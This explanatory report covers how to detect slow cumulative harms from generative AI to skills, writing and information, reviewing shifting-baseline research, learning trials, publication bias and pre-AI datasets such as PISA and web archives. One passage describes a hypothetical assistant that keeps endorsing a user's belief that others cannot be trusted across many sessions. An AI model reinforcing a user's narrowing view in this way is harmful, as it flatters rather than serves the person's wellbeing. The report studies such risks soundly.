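# Detecting slow cumulative harms from AI deployment without historical baselines

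## Why gradual harms escape notice

A slow cumulative harm is a loss that builds up through many small effects, each too small to notice or report as an event. Overfishing is the standard example, since no single catch depletes a fishery. Generative AI (software that produces text, images or other content on request) came into wide use after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and researchers have since worried that it could cause such losses. These are hard to prove because few people measured the relevant quantities beforehand, and people's sense of what is normal tends to shift as conditions change.

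The running examples here are possible harms to skills, writing and information. A student who has a chatbot do their homework, or a doctor who relies on software to read scans, may lose a skill or never acquire it. The work still gets done, often better than before, so nothing seems wrong until the person has to work without AI.

One worry about AI-assisted writing is that texts will grow more alike, because many people now draft with the help of a few AI models, and each model may nudge its users toward the same phrases and ideas. Any one of those texts may be good, even better than what its author would have written alone.

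Information is the most diffuse of the three. Readers depend on articles, references and search results being mostly right. Fabricated papers and confident errors can gradually make these sources less reliable, though each addition is trivial next to the existing material.

Showing that a gradual harm has happened requires three concepts. A historical baseline is a measurement of the same quantity from before AI could have affected it. Exposure is how much AI a person, group, task or body of text has been subject to, and since when. The counterfactual is what the quantity would be today if nobody had deployed AI. It often differs from the baseline, though the two are easy to confuse.

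Comparing today's level with a single earlier year can mistake an existing trend for a harm from AI. *The decline in reading for pleasure over 20 years*, an analysis of a national survey of how people spend their days, found that the share of Americans who read for pleasure on an average day fell from 28% in 2004 to 16% in 2023, or about 3% a year. Nearly all of that decline came before generative AI. If a 2026 survey found 14.6%, some people would blame chatbots for the drop since 2023, but the old trend would have led to roughly the same figure. The same kind of comparison can just as easily miss a harm. If a skill had been improving for years and then stopped, its level today would match the baseline, and the comparison would not show the improvement that had been lost.

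### Shifting baselines

The idea that people's sense of normal can drift comes from fisheries science. In a 1995 paper, the biologist Daniel Pauly described what he called the shifting baseline syndrome. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as the natural state and measured losses from there. By the time the next generation began work, the stocks had shrunk further, and the smaller stocks became the new baseline. This can happen even if everyone remembers accurately, because each generation sees only a modest decline over one career and nobody sees the total. Pauly was concerned about the effect on targets, because a manager who sets out to restore the stocks of twenty years ago may be aiming for a level that was already depleted.

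Gradual harms can escape notice because people forget earlier conditions from one generation to the next. Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues interviewed fishers in the upper Gulf of California, where fishery resources had declined by at least 60% over fifty years. They reported in 2005 that young fishers named only about a quarter as many depleted species and fishing sites as old fishers did. The same gap already exists with AI, since a teacher who starts work in 2026 has never marked a class's essays from before chatbots.

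People also lose track of changes within their own lifetimes, sometimes within a few years. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) analyzed 2.18 billion tweets posted in the continental United States between 2014 and 2016. It compared the number of tweets about the weather in each county and week with how far temperatures departed from the 1981–1990 average for that place and time of year. People tweeted more about the weather when it was unusually cold in cold places or unusually hot in hot, humid places. After about five years of the same anomaly, people in the cold places no longer remarked on it. The decline appeared faster in the hot places, though the estimates there were less precise. The pattern was consistent with people judging current weather against that of two to eight years earlier, giving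 most weight to the more recent years.

People stopped commenting because extreme temperatures no longer surprised them, but they still minded the discomfort. Moore and colleagues checked this by measuring the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made those tweets more negative, and still did after five to ten years of continuous exposure. When the researchers applied the same moving window to climate projections for a high-emission future, about a quarter of the years in this century counted as cooler than expected, even though the country was warming throughout.

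Tweets are only a proxy for what people notice, and there is no particular reason to expect people to forget what prose was like in 2019 at the same rate as they forget the weather. But as an illustration, if people judged prose against what they read two to eight years earlier, then from 2031 onwards their whole reference period would fall after the release of ChatGPT.

The evidence for shifting baselines is weaker than the idea's fame suggests. Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, found the effect in the British public's perceptions of birds, but noted how little empirical evidence there was. *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome* (2021), by contrast, reports interviews with 44 professionals and volunteers who manage, monitor or set targets for birds in England. Their experience made no significant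 difference to how abundant they thought six species were, had once been or ought to be. A sample this small could have missed a real effect, but the analysis suggests that any such effect would be too small to matter in practice. A plausible explanation is that people who work with bird counts don't have to rely on memory alone.

Being near the thing that is changing seems to help less. For *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* (2026), Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues surveyed 1,018 people in the Chinese city of Harbin and compared their answers with measurements of the local environment. Direct contact with nature mostly did not make people more accurate, although a deeper interest in it was associated with better understanding. They also extended the concept of a drifting sense of normal to cover recoveries that people fail to see.

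### Why incident reports and output tests miss them

Most systems for tracking AI harms record events. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that sorts news about AI into incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where it might. A wrongful arrest fits this scheme well, but a pupil learning slightly less algebra in a month than she otherwise would have goes unrecorded because it does not make the news.

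In August 2026 the monitor nevertheless gained an entry on this sort of harm, OECD's *Generative AI Use by Students Causes Significant Decline in Academic Performance*, about falling exam scores in China. It was prompted by a study, evidently *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), which followed 26,811 students for 30 months and found that the full loss on entrance exams took about two years to emerge. If the study is right, the harm had been building in thousands of homes during that time without producing anything to report. The explanation for filing it as an incident, which OECD marks as AI-generated, assumes the causal claim is true, so the entry adds no evidence to the study. For harms of this kind, the number of incidents recorded mostly depends on when researchers publish.

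Testing a model before release can also miss gradual harms, because developers feed it prompts and score the answers. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Every reply may be kind, plausible and free of forbidden content, so a reviewer who samples single replies would pass them all. Over many sessions, however, the assistant may keep endorsing the same account of events until the user finds it hard to consider any other. The paper acknowledges that the example is hypothetical, but it shows why a clean set of outputs cannot establish that a system is safe for years of use.

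According to the Trajectory Neglect Thesis, safety work that concentrates on vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs and identifiable incidents underestimates harms that depend on a history of use. One reason given is that a catastrophe is easy to picture and a dangerous answer is easy to copy and share, whereas a gradual loss of confidence in one's own judgment leaves no comparable trace. Causes are also harder to untangle, since a person who grows lonelier while using a chatbot may be using it because they are lonely. Finally, measuring a gradual change requires choosing an outcome, a duration and a baseline, none of which is needed to test outputs.

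The thesis is more convincing as a warning about inference than as a description of where attention goes, because Li and colleagues argue largely by analogy with social media and do not measure how much attention or money each kind of risk receives. They do not rank accumulating harms above catastrophic ones, and they accept that a change in a user is not evidence of harm until someone has specified the adverse outcome. A four-week trial of chatbot use that they cite shows why such caution is needed. The conditions researchers assigned made no significant difference to the outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did fare worse, but the researchers had not randomized the amount of use, so the trial does not establish whether the chatbot was responsible. Li and colleagues answer the objection that long studies are expensive and would delay useful products by proposing to scale the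 evidence to the product, with much more expected of a permanent personal adviser than of a tool for one isolated task.

*Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, of 86 articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 on the harms of generative AI to the information environment. Just over a third expressed the fear that AI would undermine democratic decision-making, but only nine claimed to measure any impact. All nine were one-off laboratory experiments that asked people whether they could tell AI content from human content, or whether they trusted themselves to do so, or tested whether exposure to AI content affected memory. Such an experiment can show that a fake photograph fools people when they see it, but it can't measure the effect of ten thousand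 fake photographs over five years. The review stops at 2024, so it describes the field in the first two years of generative AI's mass use and not as it is now.

Carnegie also brought together sixteen investigators and researchers to work out how one might measure such changes, and they settled on four questions that a study has to answer:

- How will it reliably detect that AI produced the content?
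- What is the baseline?
- Is the system a controlled one, such as a hospital or a court, or a sprawling one, such as a democracy?
- What else influences the outcome, and how will the study account for it?

Six of the seven scenarios that the group worked through depended on detecting AI content, and the accuracy of the available methods was in dispute. The quality of baselines also varied widely. Online fraud has a fairly good one because it is illegal and costs people money, so people were already recording losses before generative AI. The baseline for disinformation is poor because investigators mostly wrote unsystematic case studies of earlier campaigns. Some questions need two baselines. To find out whether fabricated papers are eroding scientific knowledge, Lai and colleagues would want the earlier rate of unreliable papers (databases record retractions, but mainly editors and reviewers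 know about rejections) and a long-running survey of trust in science.

The remaining two questions concern how many other factors are at work. A hospital that logs when its doctors use AI can compare that log with patient outcomes. It is harder to study whether AI-generated rumours kept people from evacuating before a hurricane. Researchers can easily count who stayed, but people also stay because the order never reached them, because they have pets or because they cannot afford to leave. A study would have to account for these other reasons before blaming the rumours. By these standards, skills are probably the most tractable of the three running examples, at least where schools hold regular closed-book exams, and information is the least tractable.

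### Declines that never happened

People can miss a real loss, but they also readily see losses that are not there. *The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) covers 177 survey questions that asked Americans between 1949 and 2019 whether other people's morals had changed. On 84% of the questions, most respondents said morals had got worse, and they said so at about the same rate in every decade. If they had been right, ratings of present-day behaviour should have fallen over the years, but those ratings stayed almost flat in a separate set of 107 questions that pollsters had repeated at intervals of ten years or more.

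Shifting baselines could in principle explain the flat line. Residents of Los Angeles might have called the traffic "heavy" in both 1942 and 2022, even though it had grown. Mastroianni and Gilbert raise this objection and reply that most of their questions concerned specific acts, such as letting a stranger go ahead in a queue. They suggest that people perceive a decline because they hear mostly bad news about strangers in the present, while bad memories fade faster than good ones. In line with this, respondents placed the start of the decline at about the time of their own birth.

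Young people attract the same suspicion. *Kids these days* (Protzko and Schooler, 2019) found among 3,458 American adults that intelligent people were especially likely to think the young less intelligent, and well-read people to think that the young no longer enjoy reading. Protzko told UCSB, his university, that the impression about intelligence cannot have come from the facts, because test scores had been rising from one generation to the next. Reading for pleasure, however, has declined among Americans in general, according to the time-use survey, so a complaint can be right even when the person making it has no good grounds for it. The same problem applies to AI, because a lecturer's sense that students write worse than they did in 2019 could come from a change in the students or from the lecturer's memory, and it would feel the same either way.

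The finding that morals have not declined needs the same scrutiny. The blogger Scott Alexander objects in Astral Codex Ten's *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?* that most of the repeated questions cover only about 2000 to 2015, too short a period to test a belief about the good old days. He also suggests that each generation may be judging the present by the standards it grew up with. The decline people report would then be real by those standards, even if later generations don't share them.

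Astral Codex Ten's most useful objection is statistical. In one of the longest survey series, the share of Americans who think that most people can be trusted fell from about 45% to about 30% over some fifty years. Mastroianni and Gilbert class this as negligible, partly because the year of the survey explains only about 0.8% of the variation in answers. Astral Codex Ten is unsure whether that is a fair description, and the arithmetic supports the doubt. If the share falls in a straight line from 45% to 30%, with equal numbers interviewed each year, the variance due to the year is 0.15² ÷ 12, or about 0.0019. The variance of individual yes-or-no answers around an average of 37.5% is 0.375 × 0.625, or about 0.234. The first figure is only about 0.8% of the second, even though the share of people who say yes has fallen by a third.

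## Choosing what to measure

The dispute over the trust survey was about which statistic best describes a change that both sides could see. People who worry about AI often haven't settled the more basic question of what they think is changing. For example, the claim that chatbots are "deskilling" programmers can mean several things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

### What deskilling can mean

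A decline in how well people work without AI can mean several things, and each calls for a different measurement. Suppose a hospital switches off its scan-reading software for a week, and its doctors miss more tumours than doctors there did ten years ago. The experienced doctors may have lost the skill, while the younger ones may never have acquired it. Or they may all still be able to read scans, but have got used to help and try less hard without it. The software may also be so dependable that nobody will ever need to read a scan alone, in which case the decline is real but may not matter.

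| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| People lost a skill they had | The same people do worse unaided than they did before they started using AI |
| People never acquired the skill | Learners who trained with AI do worse unaided than similar learners who trained without it |
| People try less when AI is withdrawn | They skip more questions or give up sooner, and their scores recover when correct answers earn money |
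| The skill is no longer needed | Unaided scores fall, but nothing that depends on the skill gets worse, even when the tool fails |

In the 2026 review *Is AI making us stupid?*, the psychologists Cash, Kelly and colleagues expect people who hand a task over entirely to AI to have trouble both acquiring the skill and keeping it, since both depend on practice. They cite a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies as an example of skill decay. They are less worried about basic abilities such as working memory and attention. Programmes that try to train these abilities mostly improve performance on the training task itself, which suggests that the abilities are hard to change and may also be hard to erode. Whether decades of AI use, or use in early childhood, would have a different effect is an open question. A study is more likely to find a loss if it tests the particular skill that people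 have handed over, because scores on a general intelligence test could stay flat even if accountants lost the ability to read a balance sheet.

### Testing people without the AI

The work people produce with AI is the easiest thing to measure, but it is a poor guide to what they can do alone. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, writes Y for what a person produces with AI, and K₀ and K₁ for what the same person can do without it before and after a period of use. The change in skill is ΔK = K₁ − K₀. A chatbot company can observe Y in millions of conversations but can't observe K₀ or K₁, because users don't stop to take a test without the chatbot.

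Y and K can move in opposite directions. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomized experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. The students attended four 90-minute maths sessions in about fifty classrooms, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints instead of solutions, and some without AI. Fan reports that practice scores were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot than without AI, and 127% higher with the version that gave hints. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while students who had received hints showed no detectable loss. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have concluded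 that both chatbots were helping students learn.

An unaided test can still mislead if it comes right after practice, because people forget. Difficult-feeling practice often produces more durable learning than practice that goes smoothly, so the group that scores higher right after practice may score lower a month later. Fan's K therefore includes how much people retain after a delay and whether they can apply what they learned to unfamiliar problems. In one study Fan reviews, 120 students took a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way.

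For people who keep working with AI, the most important unaided skill may be spotting its mistakes. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a trial built around this idea at the AI company Anthropic. It included 52 software engineers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The engineers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half of them had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, in which they had to find errors, explain what a piece of code did and answer questions about the ideas behind the library.

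The engineers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it 67%, according to Anthropic. In the paper, the gap is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because the engineers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves.

It takes some effort to keep people from using AI on a test meant to be unaided. In their first pilot study, Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of the people in the no-AI group had used AI anyway. After stricter warnings the figure was still about 25%, so they moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. An unsupervised online test would have the same problem, and it would tend to hide a loss of skill because people who had come to depend on AI could keep using it.

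### What short experiments have found

Lower effort is harder to measure than lower ability. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tried to measure both in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, using three online trials with 1,222 participants in the United States. In the first trial, people worked through twelve fraction problems, either alone or with a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it for about ten minutes solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while people who never had it solved 74% and skipped 11%.

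The first trial probably overstated the damage. Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass that filter by asking the chatbot. For the second trial, they recruited 667 people and screened them with an unaided test at the start. The gap in problems solved shrank, with the AI group solving 71% and the control group 77%. The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, was no longer statistically significant. Both gaps were clear in the third trial, which used reading comprehension. The AI group answered 76% of the final questions correctly and skipped 8%, while the control group answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%.

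These results are unlikely to show the loss of an established skill, because adults don't forget fractions in ten minutes. Part of the gap may come from practice that the AI group missed, since the control group had worked through the same problems alone and seen their mistakes corrected. The rest may come from lower effort. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of motivation because a wrong guess carried no penalty, but someone who can't see how to start a problem may skip it too. Pay also didn't depend on correct answers, so nobody had much reason to persist. Paying half of each group for correct answers would help show whether people skipped problems because they couldn't solve them or because they didn't want to try.

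Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a gain instead. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. About half could use ChatGPT. In a March 2026 draft, the ChatGPT group scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on an unaided test straight afterwards, a gain that would lift a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. In the October version, the gain was 0.28, with 0.21 remaining a week later.

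Some of the immediate gain came from cheating. Students who had been free to use AI for the essay were more likely to break the rules on the test that followed. The estimated share of the gain due to cheating was 40% in the March draft and 17% to 22% in the October version. Nobody broke the rules a week later, so cheating did not inflate the later result, but that result is less certain because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time if AI had no effect.

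These trials may disagree partly because people used AI in different ways. Most of the AI users at Middlebury asked for explanations. A handful had the chatbot do the work, and their essays scored 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's. They did no better than the control group when they wrote alone a week later. In Liu and colleagues' second trial, people who mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints. Among the engineers, average quiz scores ranged from 24% to 86% across six styles of use, though each style had only two to seven people.

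People chose these styles themselves, so the better learners may just have been keener to learn. Trials that assign the style of use at random, as Bastani and colleagues did with their two chatbots, provide stronger evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments, and in four of them, steering people towards more active use of the same tool raised their later test scores. An average over all users can therefore be close to zero even if some people are learning more and others less.

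The two headline figures are also hard to compare because they use different units. Bastani and colleagues' figure is a 17% relative fall in exam scores, equal to about 0.19 standard deviations. The engineers' figure is a difference of 17 percentage points, equal to 0.74 standard deviations, which is nearly four times as large. But each group of engineers had only 26 people, and a rough calculation gives a plausible range of 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

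### How far to trust the averages

Averaging the published trials may give a misleading answer, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish striking results than dull ones. This is called publication bias. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, František Bartoš and colleagues re-analysed 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier studies), dozens of which had reported large average benefits from AI. They found extreme variation between studies and strong evidence of severe publication bias.

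Small trials make the problem worse, because a small trial reaches statistical significance only if its estimate happens to be large. In a review of 56 studies that Fan cites, only 21% met minimum standards for statistical power. Some studies don't measure unaided ability at all. One problem listed in *Research Syntheses on AI in Education Offer Limited Educational Insights* is the use of outcome measures that mix the student's performance with the AI's. A meta-analysis that pools such scores with exam results averages assisted performance with unaided ability.

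Publication bias may be worse in some areas than in others. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bodefeld and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics that is updated as new studies appear. It puts the probability of publication bias at 27%, down from an initial 50%, and calls this only anecdotal evidence against bias. The average benefit in the September 2026 version is 0.57 standard deviations, according to the research catalogue Stanford SCALE. In May, Fan had reported an average of 0.42 and substantial publication bias, so the estimates have already changed once as studies came in.

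So far the bias seems to have favoured benefits, which would make harms look rarer than they are. That could change, because trials that find chatbots make people worse at something now get plenty of attention, while trials that find no difference may not. A claim of harm based on one small, striking trial needs replication as much as a claim of benefit does.

### What short experiments leave open

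Short trials, however well run, can't establish a slow cumulative harm because they don't measure the effects of repeated use. Suppose one session with AI leaves people six percentage points behind, as in Liu and colleagues' second trial. If every week of use added another six points, the gap would reach 60 points in ten weeks. If the gap reflected one session's missed practice, it might stay at about six. If people had only lost patience for a while, it might be gone by the next morning. A test on the day of the session couldn't distinguish between these possibilities. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the effects accumulate or fade, or last even a few hours.

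A single follow-up test gives limited evidence of how an effect changes over time. At Middlebury, the AI group's measured lead fell from 7.2 percentage points to 3.9 over the week, but the margins of error are too wide to establish that it really shrank. To track such changes, researchers would need to repeat both the AI use and the unaided tests over months or years, with some people using AI more than others.

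Everyday use also differs from a trial. Everyone in the Middlebury trial had 35 minutes, and nearly everyone used the full time. At home, a student can stop as soon as the chatbot has finished the essay. Contractor and Reyes say their result does not imply that widespread use of AI would raise learning overall. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents, which do more of the work themselves, to cause a larger loss than the chat assistant they tested.

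### Early signs

Unaided tests over several years are slow and expensive, so it helps to find measures that change sooner and that software already records. Time spent on a task is an obvious candidate, since people who let AI do the work usually finish faster. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper discussed in FutureEd's *From the Field*, provides some support for this measure. It used data from an online learning platform and found that, after ChatGPT came out, students began to spend less time on problems that AI could easily do for them and also remembered less in supervised tests.

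People can spend less time practising with AI and still learn more. *Coach not crutch* (Lira, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,238 people practised rewriting a cover letter with an AI writing tool, practised alone or didn't practise. Those with the tool spent slightly less time than those who practised alone (3.7 minutes against 4.2) and typed about a quarter as much. When everyone wrote a new letter unaided the next day, those who had used the tool did better than those who had practised alone, by 0.41 standard deviations. In a later experiment, people who only looked at an AI-written example improved as much as those who practised with the tool, so the benefit may have come from seeing good examples.

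The main scores in this experiment may overstate the tool's benefit, because they rated letters on the same five writing principles that the tool applied. When people instead chose which of two letters deserved a job interview, they picked letters from the AI group 54% of the time and letters from people who had practised alone 50% of the time. The AI group still did better, and with less effort. In the trial with engineers, the two groups took about the same time, but the AI group learned less. A drop in time on task is a good reason to test people without AI, but it can't replace that test.

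Asking people how much they have learned is even less reliable. The Middlebury students who used ChatGPT scored better than the others but rated their own knowledge no higher. Students who were not allowed to use it guessed that it would have raised their score a week later by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the actual effect.

The gap between supervised and unsupervised marks may be a more promising sign. Fan notes that on the learning platform, unsupervised scores rose while supervised ones fell. A school could track the same gap by comparing the homework and closed-book exam marks it already has. A widening gap would show that homework had stopped being a good measure of ability, but it wouldn't prove that pupils had learned less, since homework marks could rise without exam marks falling.

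### When a decline is a harm

Even if a well-run study finds that people have become worse at something, someone still has to decide whether that matters. Calculators are a useful test case because most people accept them. If children learn long division only to get answers, little is lost when they become slower at it, because a calculator supplies the answers. If division is also meant to prepare them for algebra, a decline matters to the extent that it makes algebra harder. Liu and colleagues make this argument about fractions, which a machine can easily handle but pupils need to understand before they can go further. This suggests measuring whether pupils understand division and how they later cope with algebra, and paying less attention to their speed.

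Satellite navigation is a harder case. Lira cites research that found drivers who use it tend to have worse spatial memory, both in comparisons between drivers and when the same drivers were followed over time. This matters little for a commuter who gets lost once a year when the phone battery dies, but more for an ambulance crew that has to find an address during an outage. Some people also enjoy knowing their way around their own city, and would count losing that knowledge as a harm even if it never delayed them. A study could test how quickly ambulance crews find addresses without a device, but there is no similar test of how much a commuter should care about the loss.

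People can reasonably disagree about which skills matter, but they should do so before they see the data. Otherwise a company whose users have become worse at something can declare the skill obsolete, and a critic can call any decline a harm. Shen and Tamkin registered the marking scheme for their quiz before they ran the trial. They also left out questions that required writing code, because an AI query or a web search easily fixes syntax errors. A reader who thinks programmers should be able to write code from memory can see exactly where they disagree with the study.

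A written criterion for trainee programmers might be that AI has done harm if, after a year, those who train with it find at least 10% fewer planted errors in unfamiliar code than those who train without it. The criterion should include the reason this matters, which might be that their employer relies on them to check code written by AI. It should also include the number of trainees needed to detect a 10% difference, so that nobody can take a study of twenty people as proof that there was no harm. If the employer later finds a better way to check the code, the reason no longer holds, and the same difference might not count as a harm.

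## Finding reference points in records made before AI

An employer can set a criterion today and test next year's trainees against it. Finding out whether people or texts have already changed is harder, because it requires measurements from before AI. Existing datasets provide some of these. There are good records of how well schoolchildren and adults did in supervised tests, how people wrote on the web and in scientific papers, and how much money fraud victims reported losing. There are few usable records of how reliable people's everyday information was, or how well most professionals worked without software.

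An old dataset can still make a bad baseline. Before relying on one, a researcher should check five things:

1. The data start before exposure in that domain, preferably several years before.
2. The sampling stayed stable, so the later data describe the same kind of people, pages or cases as the earlier data.
3. The instrument stayed unchanged. A new test format or scoring rule can move the average even if ability stays the same.
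4. The researcher knows whether people could use AI during the measurement. Supervised exams pass this check, and homework marks fail it.
5. Researchers can still get the data, and somebody is still collecting them in the same way.

Few datasets pass all five, but some failures matter less than others. Researchers can often correct for a change in sampling if someone documented it. It is much harder to work out years later who used a chatbot during a test.

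### When "before AI" ends

The first check depends on when exposure began, and there is no single date for that. Most studies use November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, which makes sense for questions about chatbots, but other kinds of AI were in use earlier. US regulators approved the first software for marking suspicious areas on mammograms in 1998. Google launched its translation service in 2006, the grammar checker Grammarly appeared in 2009, and from 2014 pupils could photograph an equation and get a worked solution from the app Photomath. Recommender systems had also been shaping what people read and watched on social media and video sites for years before ChatGPT.

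Whether these earlier tools spoil a baseline depends on the claim. If the claim is that chatbots have made student essays more alike, essays from 2021 are a fair reference. Many students had run theirs through a grammar checker, but grammar checkers were part of the conditions that chatbots then changed. If the claim is about writing software in general, 2021 is far too late. A claim about "AI" has to name the technology before it can be matched to a baseline.

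Some AI-written text was already online before ChatGPT, because OpenAI had been selling access to an earlier model, GPT-3, since 2020. The amount is hard to estimate. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, found essentially none among newly published web pages before ChatGPT's release. But in their tests, the detector they used failed to recognise text from two older-style models, so it could have missed some early AI writing. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, used a related detector, which flagged 1.0% to 1.1% of .com pages in every half-year of 2021 and 2022. If early AI writing had caused most of those flags, the share should have grown as the tools spread. It stayed flat, so most of the flags were probably false alarms, and pages from those years still make a reasonable baseline.

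Many groups took up chatbots years after the release. According to the OECD, only 46% of 15-year-olds in OECD countries were using them at least weekly to help them learn by 2025. Younger children may have started later still. On one learning platform, chatbots had no detectable effect on the time American ten-year-olds spent on problems, even by 2025. For a group like this, test results from 2023 or 2024 may still belong to the pre-period, the data from before exposure began. It is best to date exposure separately for each group, using usage logs or surveys, and to leave out the years when adoption was under way if nobody knows who had started.

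Using an unexposed group as the reference point works better for skills than for writing or information. People who have never used a chatbot still read web pages that others wrote with one, so for information there may be no unexposed group after 2022.

### Verdicts on the main candidates

| Record | Main weakness | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Web archives | The mix of sites changes between crawls | Good, if researchers sort pages by publication date |
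| Scientific abstracts | The mix of fields and countries shifts | Good |
| Wikipedia's edit history | Bots wrote much of some smaller editions | Good for the large editions |
| Stack Overflow posts | Far fewer people post now | Good up to 2022, poor afterwards |
| PISA (15-year-olds, international) | Rounds come years apart, and small changes don't show | Good for large changes |
| PIAAC (adults, international) | Rounds come about ten years apart | Good baseline, slow follow-up |
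| NAEP long-term trend (US children) | The next round is in 2033 | Very good baseline, slow follow-up |
| Learning-platform logs | The company controls access | Good where it logs supervision |
| Hospital quality registries | Later entries describe doctors working with AI | Good for the period before adoption |
| Fraud statistics | Losses were already rising fast | Usable with a long pre-period |
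| Retraction databases | Retractions come years after publication | Weak for recent papers |
| Trust surveys | They record trust but not the reasons for it | Usable for levels, weak for causes |
| Influence campaigns and rejected papers | Nobody counted them systematically | No usable baseline yet |

### Archives of text

Changes in text are easier to measure in retrospect than changes in skills, because anyone can apply today's methods to a page saved in 2015. If the archive kept the page unchanged, the same method can be used for every year. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, has saved web pages since 1996, and Common Crawl has published large snapshots of the web since 2008.

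Web archives are difficult to sample because their coverage is uneven. The Internet Archive can crawl far more pages than it used to, and it saves popular sites much more often than obscure ones. A random sample of its pages would therefore reflect changes in the crawler as well as the web. To limit this, Dolezal and colleagues sampled pages by the date the Archive first saved them, file type, depth within the site and the ending of the web address. They also drew fewer pages from heavily archived sites and used the oldest saved copy of each page.

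Their sample begins in August 2022, so it covers only the four months before ChatGPT. That is enough to show a jump in AI writing but not to show whether web pages were already becoming more alike. Other researchers could extend the sample backwards, since the Archive holds much older pages. Bestvater and colleagues used 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, covering January 2021 to July 2026.

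A crawl's date can also mislead, because a snapshot from July 2026 includes pages that people wrote twenty years earlier. In that snapshot, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in 10% of all pages but in more than a third of those published after ChatGPT's release. Old pages would dilute any change in writing, so a researcher who compared whole snapshots could wrongly conclude that little had changed.

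Scientific abstracts avoid much of this trouble. PubMed, a public database of biomedical papers, holds tens of millions of them with publication dates, and most are short and written for the same purpose. The mix of countries and fields changes over time, and the number of papers about COVID-19 rose sharply from 2020, so comparisons should be made within a field where possible.

Wikipedia stores every version of every article with the time of each edit, so anyone can see how an article read on a given day in 2019. The large editions are a good reference, but in some small ones, such as the edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, a bot wrote most of the articles long before ChatGPT.

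AI has changed the sample of people who post on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Posting has fallen steeply since ChatGPT came out, and the programmers who still post are probably those whose questions a chatbot couldn't answer. If posts from 2025 are harder or better written than those from 2019, the difference may not reflect a change in programmers in general.

None of these archives records whether an author used AI, so they fail the fourth check for anything written after 2022. They still work as baselines, but the later text needs a separate estimate of how much AI was used to write it.

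### Tests of skills

PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds in reading, maths and science, began in 2000. The 2025 round tested 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies, and average scores in maths and reading were the lowest on record. Since 2015, they have fallen by 28 points in reading and 22 in maths (OECD, 2026). Because students sit the test at school under supervision, it fairly measures unaided performance both before and after chatbots.

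PISA is weaker on sampling and instruments. Chalkbeat (2026) reports that too few American schools gave complete responses in 2025, so the OECD couldn't rule out bias in the US results or tell which direction it would run. Only Albania's results were similarly uncertain. The test changed in 2015, when most countries moved from paper to computers. According to the OECD, PISA also stopped marking unanswered questions at the end of the test as wrong. The OECD left the earlier scores as they were and allowed for extra uncertainty when comparing rounds.

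This extra uncertainty, called the link error, limits what PISA can detect. OECD's *Comparing reading, mathematics and science performance across PISA cycles* (2019) gives a link error of 3.93 points for reading between 2015 and 2018. A change must exceed about 1.96 × 3.93, or 7.7 points, to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level, even if every country tested an unlimited number of students. A 15-year-old typically gains about 20 points in a year of school, so a loss of more than a third of a year's learning could go undetected. A slow decline would have to continue for several rounds before PISA could detect it.

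Lower scores can also reflect lower effort, as in the short experiments with chatbots. In most countries, students reported trying less hard on the 2025 test than students had in 2018 or 2022, according to OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, and the share of fast, wrong answers in reading rose. But tiredness doesn't seem to explain the fall. OECD found that in most countries, reading scores fell at least as much among students who happened to take reading in the first hour as among those who took it in the second. Students were also slightly less likely than before to tick the same answer all the way down a questionnaire.

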